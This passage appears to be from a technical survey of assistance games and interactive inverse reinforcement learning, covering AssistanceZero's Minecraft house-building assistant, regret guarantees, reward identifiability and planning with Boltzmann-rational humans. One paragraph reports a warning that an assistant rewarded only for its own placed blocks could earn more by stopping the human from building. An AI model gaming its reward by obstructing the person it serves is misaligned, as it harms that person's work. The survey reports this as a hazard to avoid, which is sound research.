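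The block task supports their claim about control. With a prior of 0.25, the literal robot builds the L whatever the person does, while the pragmatic robot builds whichever shape the person signals. But the person has to know the signal to use this control. Someone who wants the L but starts at the side without thinking about the robot will get the wide shape from the pragmatic robot, whereas the literal robot would have built the L.

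The reply is strongest when the robot's prior is wrong. Suppose half of all people want the wide shape, but the robot still starts with a 0.25 probability for it. The literal robot is right 50% of the time, while the pragmatic robot is right 75% of the time even if nobody teaches, because it no longer relies on its mistaken prior. In this task, the pragmatic robot does better than the literal one with people who aren't teaching whenever more than a third of them want the wide shape.

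So the reply doesn't refute the objection. Milli and Dragan's ranking assumes that the literal robot makes the best response to a literal human, which requires a correct prior. When the prior is correct and few people teach, the literal robot remains the better choice on average. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also don't explain why the pragmatic robot did no better with people who were trying to teach. A study that let people see the robot's responses and learn its signals would test their claim more directly.

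Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead of making them expect more teaching. The middle inequality in their ranking supports this, because a person who learns to teach a literal robot does at least as well as one who doesn't.

### Building houses with an AI

Most work on assistance games has used about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in Minecraft, a block-building video game, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. The space is 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, with ten block types and over 20,000 possible actions. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1. Because there are far more possible plans than actions, no single action can identify the plan.

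Laidlaw and colleagues used a fixed model of how people build, which turned the game into a POMDP for the assistant alone. They found that an assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to do almost nothing. Its early guesses were mostly wrong and lost points, and the reward also depended on the human's actions, which made it hard to determine which of the assistant's actions had helped.

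Rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this changes the game in a potentially dangerous way. The assistant could earn more reward by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching through possible future moves. A neural network predicts the type of block that belongs at each location and the person's next action. The search uses these predictions to simulate the results of each action the assistant could take, and averages the reward over the houses the person might be building. The network also learns to suggest good actions and estimate their long-term value.

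The following results are for new houses and a simulated human.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's block actions | House built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well when it acted without searching, so its advantage over PPO came from training rather than extra computation during play.

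The assistant's performance also depended on the human model it trained with. Models that maximised reward built at least 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people built 42%. Models that imitated recordings of five people predicted individual actions well but built too slowly. The best assistants trained with a model that combined imitation with planning, and this model built 44% in the same time. This approach avoids part of the dispute over literal and pedagogic humans, because the assistant learns to respond to behaviour that resembles the recordings, whatever mixture of working and teaching they contain.

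Sixteen people then built the same house four times, in varying order, after practising: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper and with an AI trained to imitate such a helper. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitator's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that it learned from corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed others that were also too high.

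The study shows that an assistance game of this size can produce a useful assistant. It is weaker evidence that the approach beats imitation in general, because the imitator was trained on 10,000 simulated games of a human building alone and then on only nine recorded sessions of a human helper. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test RLHF, which they considered hard to apply to this task. They propose treating chat messages as actions in a future assistance game for language models. In a coding version, the reward could come from tests that the user can't see, so the assistant would be rewarded for fixing bugs the user hadn't noticed.

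### Guarantees for repeated games

AssistanceZero has no guarantee of how close it gets to the best possible pair of policies. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves such guarantees for a simpler game. The game has T rounds, and the human's goal can change between rounds, but not in response to earlier play. In each round, the human sees the goal and acts, the assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1.

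They measure success by assistance regret, the gap between the reward the players earn and what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Finding that pair by brute force is impractical, because even with ten goals and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ pairs.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues simplify the search by treating the assistant's policy as a menu. The policy attaches one response to each human action, and the human picks the item that best suits the current goal. A menu's value for goal θ is therefore the reward from its best item. New items bring diminishing returns, because a better alternative may already be on the menu. For example, offering coffee helps a coffee drinker less if the menu already has a tea they like.

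Functions with diminishing returns are called submodular. Efficient algorithms can find menus worth at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best one. If the best pair of policies would average 0.9 per round, the guarantee approaches 0.57. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction, unless problems that computer scientists believe are hard turn out to be easy.

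The two players also have to coordinate while learning separately. In this method, the human computes a good pair of policies from past goals, plays the human's part, and changes policy only about √T times. The assistant keeps a separate learner for each human action and adapts its responses to the rewards it sees. The human leads by keeping its policy steady while the assistant adapts, as in the repeated games of an earlier section.

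An assistant that must track p different policies loses about √(pT) in total. When p is about √T, the shortfall from the 63% benchmark therefore grows as T^¾, and the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the players agree on a code beforehand, the human can announce each new policy through a short sequence of actions. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the shortfall then grows only as √T, which is the best possible rate.

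These guarantees require the human to follow the algorithm too, which few people could do unaided. The assistant never sees the goal, but it also has to see the reward after every round, so someone has to tell it how well it did. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open the case of a long task with a single fixed goal, such as building a house.

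## What a human's responses reveal about the shared reward

The assistant described by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues relies on seeing the reward after every round. In Kleine Büning and colleagues' model of interactive IRL, the AI never observes the reward and has to infer it from how the human responds to its commitments.

### An AI that leads without seeing the reward

The model uses the two-agent Markov decision process from the first section, with a joint reward r(s) for being in state s. Both players know the transition probabilities, but only the human knows r. In each episode, the AI commits to a policy π₁ and the human responds with a policy π₂. The AI then observes either the human's full policy or only the states and actions that occurred, and uses everything it has observed so far to choose its next policy.

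The results below assume that the AI sees the human's full policy, including what the human would have done in states the episode never reached. Kleine Büning and colleagues suggest this is reasonable if episodes are long or the AI repeats the same commitment several times.

Each choice of π₁ gives the human a different induced environment. The states, the human's actions, the reward and the discount factor stay the same from one episode to the next, and only the transitions change. In the maze, for example, a person with the same target takes different routes through different layouts.

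In standard IRL the environment is fixed, which can hide part of the reward. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an expert who walks to the nearest of three goal squares while avoiding lava. In one maze, the expert never visits the other two goals, however long an observer watches. An observer who watches the expert in three well-chosen mazes can locate all three goals and most of the lava.

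In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' general definition of an assistance game, both players act at every step. Turn-taking is a special case, though Kleine Büning and colleagues cite it as the difference from their own model, interactive IRL, in which the players act simultaneously. A more important difference is that the human in an assistance game may teach. In interactive IRL, the human chooses the best response to the AI's current commitment and ignores later episodes, so any deliberate effort to gain information comes from the AI.

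An assistance game starts with a probability distribution over goals, whereas the analysis below starts with every possible reward function and removes those that conflict with the human's responses. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that an assistance game takes place in a single environment, so several rewards may still fit the human's behaviour. The human can help narrow them down by teaching, but an AI that can change the environment doesn't have to rely on that teaching.

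### Which rewards fit a response

A reward function is feasible if the human's response would have been optimal under it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell derived a test for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), and Kleine Büning and colleagues apply it to the induced environment.

Let P_π be the table of state-to-state probabilities under the two players' policies, and P_b the table if the human takes action b in every state instead. As in the first section, the values of the states are V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹r. Following π₂ from the start is worth r + γP_πV, and taking action b once before following π₂ is worth r + γP_bV. A policy is optimal exactly when no such one-step change would improve it in any state, so γ(P_π − P_b)V must be at least zero everywhere. Dividing by γ and substituting for V gives

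(P_π − P_b)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every action b,

where the inequality must hold in every state. The division requires γ to be above 0. If γ were 0, the human would care only about the reward of the current state, which no action can change, so their behaviour would reveal nothing.

The inequalities are linear in r, and each episode adds one for every state and every action that the human could have taken there but didn't. The feasible reward set contains the rewards that satisfy all the inequalities collected so far. New episodes can shrink this set but never enlarge it, and it includes the true reward as long as the human best-responds.

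The AI can use other kinds of evidence in the same way (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*). For example, if the human says that one sequence of events was at least as good as another, the total reward of the first must be at least that of the second. The AI can add this inequality to those from the human's responses.

### What no response can distinguish

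Two reward functions r and r′ lead to the same behaviour in every environment if r′ = λr + c**1**, where λ is a positive number, c is any number and **1** is a list of ones. Kleine Büning and colleagues call r′ a positive affine transformation of r. Converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit is one example.

To see why the AI can't distinguish r′ from r, note that each row of P_π sums to 1, so P_π**1** = **1** and (I − γP_π)**1** = (1 − γ)**1**. Applying the inverse gives (I − γP_π)⁻¹**1** = **1**/(1 − γ). The values under r′ are therefore

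V′ = λV + c**1**/(1 − γ).

The constant adds the same amount to the value of every state, so it cancels when the human compares two actions, leaving (P_π − P_b)V′ = λ(P_π − P_b)V. Because λ is positive, r′ satisfies the same inequalities as r. This holds for any transition probabilities, so the AI can't distinguish r′ from r by choosing a different commitment.

This ambiguity is harmless because all these rewards recommend the same joint policies. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish it from ambiguity that remains only because the observer has seen too few environments. They fix the units by giving the best state a reward of 1 and the worst a reward of 0. For example, rewards of 25, 17 and 5 become 1, 0.6 and 0.

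If λ is 0, the reward is the same in every state. Every policy is then equally good, so no human response can rule this reward out. An AI that settled on it would have no reason to help, so setting λ to 0 is not a harmless rescaling. Kleine Büning and colleagues count constant rewards among the transformations of r by allowing λ = 0, but their statement that all these transformations lead to the same optimal joint policy holds only when λ is above 0.

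The AI can exclude constant rewards. If the true reward is constant, the human may act in any way, including as if they preferred some states to others. The AI would then infer preferences that don't exist, but this would do no harm, since all policies would be equally good.

### Three rooms

Rooms A, B and C give rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0 for each step the human spends in them. The human starts in B and can stay there or leave through a door. The AI chooses p, the probability that the door leads to A rather than C. The human cannot leave A or C after entering. The human knows p but not which room they will reach. At the start, the AI knows that A is the best room and C the worst, but not how much B is worth.

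Let a, b and c be the rewards of the three rooms. If the human stays in B, Ng and Russell's inequality becomes

b ≥ pa + (1 − p)c.

If the human leaves, the inequality reverses. With a = 1 and c = 0, staying shows that B is worth at least p, and leaving shows that it is worth at most p.

| Chance that the door leads to A | Human's response | Possible values of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Stays in B | 0.5 to 1 |
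| 0.75 | Leaves | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 0.625 | Leaves | 0.5 to 0.625 |

Each lottery sets p to the midpoint of the remaining range for B, so each response halves that range. After ten responses, the AI would know B's value to within a thousandth. If it had offered only the lottery at p = 0.5, it would have learned only that B lies between 0.5 and 1, however many times the human chose.

These responses also show that A is at least as good as C, even if the AI didn't know this beforehand. Staying at p = 0.5 means b ≥ 0.5a + 0.5c, and leaving at p = 0.625 means b ≤ 0.625a + 0.375c. Both can be true only if a ≥ c.

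Amin and Singh use the same method for any number of states. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states with a knockout tournament, in which the human chooses between pairs of states. One environment can test many pairs at once, so each round takes one experiment. The human then chooses between each remaining state and a lottery over the best and worst states, and the experimenter adjusts all the lotteries in parallel. The number of environments grows only logarithmically with the number of states, and the experimenter needs no prior knowledge of the reward.

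### Identifying the reward in a single episode

Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that one episode can be enough to narrow the possible rewards to the true reward and its affine transformations, including constant rewards. Their theorem assumes that the human responds optimally and that the AI can induce any transition probabilities. Under these assumptions, the AI has some policy π₁ to which the human's best response fits only those rewards.

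The proof constructs such an environment for a human with two actions. Let N be the number of states. Action 1 leads to every state with equal probability, wherever the human is. If the human always takes it, the future looks the same from every state, so the states' values differ only by their immediate rewards. The test for action 2 in state s then reduces to

φₛ · r ≥ 0,

where φₛ lists each next state's probability under action 1 minus its probability under action 2. In other words, the expected reward of the next state must be at least as high with action 1 as with action 2.

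The AI sets the probabilities for action 2 so that, in N − 1 of the states, the two actions are equally good under the true reward r* and the φₛ add up to zero. Suppose the human takes action 1 in all of these states. Then, for any feasible reward r, each φₛ · r is at least zero and their sum is zero, so each must be zero. Every feasible reward therefore makes the human indifferent in these N − 1 states, as r* does. The AI can choose the φₛ so that the only rewards with this property have the form λr* + c**1**, where λ may be negative. In the remaining state, action 1 is strictly better under r*, which rules out negative λ.

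The following environment applies this construction to the three rooms. In this version, the human can move on from every room.

| Current room | Action 1: chances of A, B, C | Action 2: chances of A, B, C | Expected next reward: action 1, action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/15, 10/15, 3/15 | 0.533, 0.533 |
| B | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 8/15, 0, 7/15 | 0.533, 0.533 |
| C | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/10, 3/10, 6/10 | 0.533, 0.28 |

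If the human always takes action 1, the choice in room A shows that b ≤ 0.6a + 0.4c, and the choice in room B shows that b ≥ 0.6a + 0.4c, so b = 0.6a + 0.4c. The choice in room C shows that a ≥ c. With a = 1 and c = 0, B must be worth exactly 0.6. The AI has in effect offered the human a choice between B and the lottery at p = 0.6 twice, with action 1 selecting the lottery in room A and B in room B.

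### An environment built from the answer

The AI can design this environment only if it already knows that B is worth 0.6. The theorem proves that an ideal environment exists, but it doesn't give the AI a way to find it. Amin and Singh's method doesn't require the AI to know B's value in advance, but it needs more episodes and reaches any desired accuracy instead of an exact answer.

Kleine Büning and colleagues conclude from the theorem that the AI can check in a single episode whether any given reward is correct. The AI commits to the policy that would be ideal if that reward were correct, and accepts the guess if the human's response leaves only affine transformations of it feasible. A wrong guess can never pass, because the true reward always remains feasible.

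But a correct guess can fail the test, because the human is indifferent in N − 1 of the N states and may break these ties in different ways. Suppose the human takes action 2 in room A and action 1 in the other two rooms. This is also a best response, but now the choices in A and B both show only that b ≥ 0.6a + 0.4c. Rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0 would fit the human's choices as well as the true rewards do, so the AI would reject its correct guess.

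The construction identifies the reward if the human takes the same action in every tied state. If the human never randomises, only two of the 2^(N−1) ways to break the ties do this. That is two of four with three rooms, and two of 512 with ten. Randomising in the tied states would solve the problem if the AI could see the probabilities, because an optimal player mixes two actions only when they are equally good. The corollary about checking guesses therefore needs an assumption about ties that Kleine Büning and colleagues don't state.

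Any design in which a single response identifies the reward exactly must leave the human indifferent between their chosen action and another in at least one state. If the human strictly preferred their chosen action in every state, the whole response would stay optimal after a small enough change to any one room's reward. With three or more rooms of different value, some of these changes produce rewards that aren't affine transformations of the original.

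An AI that doesn't need an exact answer can avoid depending on how the human breaks ties. It could set the comparison in room A at p = 0.61 and the one in room B at p = 0.59. A human who values B at 0.6 would then strictly prefer action 1 in both rooms, and the response would place the value of B between 0.59 and 0.61. However, narrowing this range brings the two actions in each room closer in value, which makes a Boltzmann-rational human more likely to choose the worse one.

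### How much control the AI needs

The theorem also assumes that the AI can induce any transition probabilities, which requires a very large number of actions. A policy can only average over the AI's actions, so it guarantees an outcome only if every action it uses does. The AI therefore needs a separate action for every way of assigning a definite destination to each of the human's actions. With three rooms and two human actions, that is 3² = 9 actions. The maze in Kleine Büning and colleagues' experiments has 392 states and four human actions, so the AI, which had six actions, would need 392⁴, or about 24 billion.

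Full control is sufficient but not necessary. In the first version of the three-room example, the AI can measure B's value to any precision even though it controls only where one door leads.

With less control, the AI may be able to place only rough limits on the reward. Amin and Singh describe a grid in which the experimenter can only build walls. The agent always walks to square x, so the experimenter can't tell whether another square, y, is worth anything. The experimenter can build walls that put x at least 11 steps away and y no more than four. If the agent then goes to y, y must be worth at least γ⁷ times as much as x, assuming the other squares are worth nothing. At γ = 0.8, this is about 21% of x's value.

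In this grid, extra distance replaces the lottery, but distances come only in whole steps. Suppose rooms A and B were squares on the grid and everything else had a reward of 0, like C. At γ = 0.8, walking two steps further to A multiplies A's value by 0.64, and the human would still prefer A to B. Three extra steps multiply it by 0.512, and the human would choose B. The AI would learn that B is worth between 0.512 and 0.64, and no arrangement of walls could narrow that range.

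Even so, several imperfect environments can be much better than one. In Amin and Singh's simulations on ten-by-ten grids, where the highest reward was 10, the largest error in any square's estimated reward was more than 5 with the best single environment they tried. When experimenters have only a limited set of environments, Amin and Singh propose choosing the one guaranteed to shrink the feasible set the most.

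Kleine Büning and colleagues relate the problem to a measure of influence from earlier work. An AI's influence is the most it can change the next-state probabilities by switching actions, across all states and human actions. Interactive IRL becomes standard IRL in a fixed environment when the AI has zero influence. If the human has zero influence, the AI can learn nothing about the reward from their actions.

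Between these extremes, influence is a poor guide to what the AI can learn. It is a maximum over states, so an AI that can redirect the human completely in one room has the highest possible influence, 2, even if it cannot affect the human anywhere else.

### What mistakes reveal

If a human always chooses the better option, their choices show which option has the higher reward but not how much higher. If the human is Boltzmann-rational and the AI knows their reliability β, the AI can infer the size of the difference in reward from how often the human chooses the worse option.

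In the first version of the three-room example, suppose γ = 0.9, β = 1 and the door leads to A half the time. At each step in B, the human stays with probability 0.71. Doubling all the rewards would raise this to 0.86, whereas a perfect human would stay in both cases. If the AI knows β, it can therefore learn the rewards up to an added constant. Otherwise it can't learn their scale, because doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward.

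Mistakes also let the AI rule out a constant reward, because under one the human would stay exactly half the time. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar point about maximum-entropy models, in which people act partly at random but favour better options. According to the paper, the common claim that a constant reward can explain any behaviour is true only if people act optimally.

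But one environment may still not be enough. At p = 0.5, rewards of 0.8, 0.5 and 0 would also make the human stay with probability 71%, because B is again worth 0.1 more than the lottery. The AI could not distinguish these rewards from the true ones with any amount of data from that lottery. At p = 0.25, the human would stay with probability 96% under the true rewards and 94% under the others, so the AI could tell them apart with enough observations.

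Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove more generally that an observer can identify the reward from maximum-entropy behaviour in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which several experts with the same reward, acting in different environments, reveal it up to an added constant. It notes that a single expert would do just as well if the environment changed over time and the expert adapted to the changes. Interactive IRL fits this description, with the AI causing the changes.

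*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) identifies two kinds of difference between rewards that an observer can't detect in a fixed environment, however much data they collect. One is a difference in the rewards of states that the human can't reach. The other is potential shaping, which adds a bonus when the human enters a state and subtracts it, adjusted for discounting, when they leave. These changes cancel out over time, so they don't affect which actions the human prefers.

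### A human who chooses in order to inform

All these results assume that the human's choices reflect only the current episode. A person who knows that the AI is learning might choose differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that designers should expect people to depart from expert behaviour when this helps them communicate what they want.

Suppose the AI offers the lottery at p = 0.5. The human would do better to stay in B, but worries that the AI would then infer that B is their favourite room. They go through the door instead, to signal that they prefer A. This loses them an average reward of 0.1 per step for the rest of the episode, but if the AI infers their preference correctly, it could lead them straight to A in every later episode.

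But an AI that treats this choice as a best response concludes that B is worth at most 0.5. This rules out the true value of 0.6, and later responses can't restore it, because the feasible set never grows.

The AI might never notice the mistake. If it kept halving the range, it would next offer lotteries with a 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375 chance of A. The human, no longer trying to send a message, would stay in B each time. The AI's estimate would move toward 0.5, and no response would contradict it. If the AI later had to choose for the human between B and a lottery with a 0.55 chance of A, it would pick the lottery, even though B is better.

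The AI could catch the error by testing a value it had already ruled out. If it offered the lottery at p = 0.55, the human would stay in B, which implies that B is worth at least 0.55. An AI that knew A was better than C would then see that the human's choices couldn't all have been best responses.

If the AI didn't know which of the two rooms was better, the same test could mislead it. The human's choices would imply that 0.55a + 0.45c ≤ b ≤ 0.5a + 0.5c, which requires c ≥ a. Once the AI excluded constant rewards, it would conclude that C was the best room, although the human had gone through the door to point to A.

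Allowing for mistakes helps only if the AI expects them often enough. Kleine Büning and colleagues' simulated human has β = 10 and γ = 0.9. If that human valued B at 0.6, they would choose the lottery at p = 0.5 with a probability of only about 1 in 8,000 at each step. The AI would therefore treat the choice as very strong evidence against the true value, though it wouldn't rule that value out.

The AI could instead expect people to send messages, as the pragmatic robot in the previous section does. It might then misread a human who was simply choosing the better option. If it allowed for both kinds of human, leaving at p = 0.5 would be weaker evidence that B was worth less than 0.5, and the AI would need more episodes to learn B's value.

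## Cooperating while the reward is still being learned

An AI that leads has to help with the task while it is still learning the reward. Each commitment it makes affects both what it learns and how well the task goes. If it opens the wrong doors in the maze, it may learn about the reward from the human's route, but the human still collects less reward in that episode.

Kleine Büning and colleagues measure this loss as regret. The regret of an episode is the value of the best possible commitment minus the value of the one the AI made, both calculated with the true reward and the human's actual way of responding. The goal is for the AI's average regret per episode to approach zero.

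### Committing to half of the best joint plan

Suppose for now that the AI knows the reward and the human always best-responds. The AI can find the best joint policy, (π̄₁, π̄₂), by treating the problem as if one player chose both actions at every step. This single-player problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, which a computer can solve in time polynomial in the number of states and actions. The AI then commits to its own part of the joint policy, π̄₁.

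The AI loses nothing by committing to π̄₁. The human could respond with π̄₂, so their best response is worth at least as much as π̄₂ in every state. It can't be worth more, because no pair of policies beats the best joint policy. The human's best response to π̄₁ therefore achieves the best joint value, which no other commitment could exceed.

With a joint reward, it doesn't matter how the human breaks ties, because two responses that are equally good for the human are equally good for the AI. In the U/D game, by contrast, an indifferent follower could choose L instead of R and lower the leader's payoff by 2.

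An AI with the wrong reward can compute a joint policy in the same way, but the human will respond to the true reward. In the maze, the human will take the best route that the open doors allow, which may not be the route the AI expected. The AI can use this difference to correct its guess about the reward.

### Guessing a reward and acting on it

Kleine Büning and colleagues turn this into an algorithm for an AI that sees the human's full policy after each episode.

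1. Begin with any policy π₁.
2. Commit to π₁ for one episode and observe the human's response.
3. Add the inequalities implied by this response to those that define the feasible set.
4. Draw a list c of random weights, one for each state.
5. Among feasible rewards that are non-negative and sum to 1, find the reward r with the highest weighted sum c · r. If r is the same in every state, draw new weights and try again.
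6. Compute the best joint policy for r, make the AI's half the new π₁, and return to step 2.

Step 5 is a linear program, meaning that the constraints and the quantity to maximise are both linear, and computers can solve it efficiently. Requiring the rewards to sum to 1 only fixes their scale, so the three rooms' rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0 become 0.625, 0.375 and 0.

A linear program with random weights returns a corner of the feasible set. Suppose the human in the three-room example stayed in B when the door had a one-half chance of leading to A, and left when that chance was three quarters. The feasible set is then a triangle. At two corners C is worth nothing, and B is worth half as much as A at one and three quarters as much at the other. At the third corner all three rooms are worth the same.

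The true reward lies on an edge of this triangle, so step 5 can't return it. But at both of the corners with unequal rewards, the best commitment is still the right one, which is to make the door lead to A every time. The AI has no regret from then on, although it never learns exactly what B is worth.

In this example, step 5 returns a constant reward nearly half the time if the weights are equally likely to point in any direction, although Kleine Büning and colleagues call this outcome unlikely. A constant reward satisfies every inequality with equality, so it often becomes a corner of the feasible set once there are enough inequalities. As the feasible set narrows towards the true reward and its rescaled versions, the chance of drawing the constant reward approaches one half. Drawing new weights solves the problem but requires solving about twice as many linear programs.

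### When the average regret goes to zero

Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that the average regret of this algorithm converges to zero with probability 1, under three assumptions:

- The human always best-responds.
- When several policies are equally good, the human picks one of them uniformly at random.
- Harmful errors are detectable. If a non-constant reward recommends a joint policy that isn't truly optimal, then the AI's half of that policy has at least one true best response that would be a mistake under the wrong reward.

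For any commitment, the proof groups the possible rewards by which human responses they make optimal. There are finitely many groups because the human has finitely many deterministic policies. If the AI's guess leads it to make a suboptimal commitment, some best response under the true reward would be a mistake under the guess, and random tie-breaking gives the human a positive chance of playing it. If they do, neither the guess nor any other reward in its group remains feasible.

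The AI also has a finite number of deterministic commitments, so it can eliminate groups only finitely many times. Eventually every guess it can still make leads to an optimal commitment. The total regret therefore stays finite, which is stronger than the stated result.

However, it doesn't show that learning is fast. In the maze from the experiments below, the human has 4³⁹² deterministic policies, or about 10²³⁶, and the response that would expose a bad guess might be one of a huge number of tied policies. Kleine Büning and colleagues leave open how regret depends on the problem, but expect the answer to involve how much the AI can affect the transitions.

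An example shows why errors must be detectable. An AI drives a person to a café or a library, and the person only decides whether to get out or stay in the car. The library is worth 2 to them, the café 1 and the car 0. If the AI guesses that the café is best, it drives there and the person gets out, as predicted. They also get out at the library. After one trip to each, the AI knows that both places are at least as good as the car, but further trips can't show which is better. The random weights favour each place equally often, so in about half of all episodes the AI keeps choosing the café and the person gets 1 instead of 2.

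Suppose the AI could also stop halfway and let the person choose where to walk, with a 10% chance that they give up and return to the car. A single stop would probably reveal which place they prefer. But once the AI has been to both places, driving straight to one of them looks better than stopping under any reward it guesses, so this algorithm would never stop halfway. To learn more, the AI would have to choose a commitment for the information it provides. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) takes this approach, with robots that steer people towards states where their actions reveal more about their goals.

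The same trips show why tie-breaking matters. Suppose the person likes the café and the car equally. If they always get out at the café, the AI can't rule it out as the best place. If they choose at random, they will sooner or later stay in the car, which shows the café is no better. The AI will then settle on the library. Real people often break ties by habit, and the algorithm would fail with a person who always got out of the car.

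### Estimating the reward and the human's reliability together

A single mistake by the human can permanently rule out the true reward, so Kleine Büning and colleagues also give a Bayesian version that models the human as Boltzmann-rational and keeps a probability for every reward. The AI doesn't know the human's reliability β and sees only the states and actions that occur, not the full policy.

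Let π₁ᵢ be the AI's commitment in episode i, and let sᵢₕ and bᵢₕ be the state and the human's action at step h. The posterior, meaning the probability of each combination of r and β given everything observed so far, is

P(r, β | observations) ∝ P(r) P(β) ∏ᵢ ∏ₕ π₂(bᵢₕ | sᵢₕ, π₁ᵢ, r, β).

The prior P(r) is uniform over non-negative rewards that sum to 1, and P(β) is an exponential distribution, which favours low values. Each factor π₂ is exp(βQ*) for the action the human took, divided by the sum of exp(βQ*) over all available actions. The paper gives a shorter formula without these denominators, but they depend on r and β, so a program must include them. Without them, a higher β would seem to fit the data better whatever the human did, because the Q-values can't be negative when no reward is negative.

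The AI has to estimate β because the same behaviour can support opposite conclusions about the reward, depending on β. In the three-room example, suppose the door leads to A half the time, γ is 0.9, and the AI considers it equally likely that B is worth 0.6 or 0.4. The human stays in B three times and then leaves. If β is 1, these four choices favour a value of 0.6 by 1.8 to 1. If β is 10, they favour 0.4 by about 140 to 1, because a human that reliable would almost never leave a room worth 0.6 for a lottery worth 0.5.

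Fixing the sum of the rewards doesn't remove the trade-off between β and the scale of the rewards, because the differences in reward between states can still shrink while β grows. Only the priors can make one combination of β and scale more probable than another.

This matters because the AI averages r and β separately before it plans. Suppose it assigns equal probability to β = 10 with the original rewards and β = 20 with the reward differences halved. The averages are β = 15 and reward differences three quarters of their original size, which together imply human choices one eighth more sensitive to value than either combination does.

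There is no simple formula for these averages, so the AI estimates them with Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a random walk through combinations of r and β. At each step it proposes a neighbouring reward, in effect by shifting a small amount of reward between states, and draws a new β from a gamma distribution. If the new combination has a higher posterior probability, the AI moves to it. If not, it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior probability to the old, corrected for any bias in how it makes proposals. In the long run, the walk visits each combination in proportion to its posterior probability.

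After a fixed number of steps, the AI averages the values it has visited, plans its next commitment, and later resumes the walk from where it stopped. Kleine Büning and colleagues found that this "simplex walk" was more efficient and robust than other ways of proposing rewards. Their pseudocode carries over the last combination's score from the previous episode. A program should recalculate that score to include the latest trajectory; otherwise it will compare scores based on different data.

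The method needs more computation as the history grows, because for every reward the AI proposes, it must work out how the human would have planned in each environment it has created so far.

It also assumes that r and β are the same in every episode, so a person who gets better at the task would not fit the model. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for inferring rewards from imperfect people assume that those people's policies don't change over time, and it studies a human who is still learning.

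### Planning with two value functions

When the human can make mistakes, the AI's half of the best joint policy may no longer be the best policy to commit to, because the human may not play the other half. To choose well, the AI has to predict the human's mistakes and how much they would reduce the reward.

This requires two values for each state. The Boltzmann rule uses Q*, so the human compares actions as if they would make no mistakes afterwards. The planner stores this optimistic value as V̂(s) and uses it to predict the human's choices. It also stores V(s), the value the two players can expect when future mistakes are included, and uses it to choose the AI's actions.

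The planner goes through the states repeatedly. For each state s, AI action a and human action b, it computes

Q̂(s, a, b) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) V̂(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. It then predicts the probability of each b by applying the Boltzmann rule to Q̂. The AI takes the action with the highest expected V at the next step, given these probabilities. The planner updates V(s) to the expected value of that choice and V̂(s) to the highest Q̂ available to the human, and continues until V stops changing.

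Kleine Büning and colleagues tested this planner with a known reward and simulated humans of varying reliability. It consistently did better than committing to the AI's half of the best joint policy. Its advantage was largest when β was low, and at β = 20 the two performed almost identically. A similar planner for "ε-greedy" humans, who act at random on a fraction ε of steps and best-respond on the rest, also did better whenever ε was above zero.

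### Why the best commitment depends on where the human starts

The planner can still choose badly, because it picks the best action in each state separately. In a simplified version of Kleine Büning and colleagues' counterexample, the human chooses between a prize of 3 and a side room, where the AI's commitment determines whether they receive 1 or 0. There is no discounting.

With β = 1 and a side room that gives a reward of 1, the human takes the prize with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88. The expected reward is 0.88 × 3 + 0.12 × 1, or about 2.76. If the side room gives no reward, the human takes the prize with probability 0.95 and the expected reward rises to about 2.86. Each mistake then loses more reward, but the human makes enough fewer mistakes to more than offset this.

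| Human's reliability β | Side room pays 1 | Side room pays 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.25 | 2.24 | 2.04 |
| 1 | 2.76 | 2.86 |
| 3 | 2.995 | almost 3 |

When β is below about 0.52, the human is so unreliable that reducing the harm from mistakes works better than deterring them. The payment hardly matters when β is very high, because the human almost never enters the side room.

But if the human is already in the side room, paying 1 is better at every β. No single commitment is best from both starting points, so the AI has to know how likely each starting point is. At β = 1, paying 0 is better only if fewer than about 9% of episodes start in the side room. The planner always pays 1 because that is the best action in the side room, so it earns 2.76 from the start instead of 2.86.

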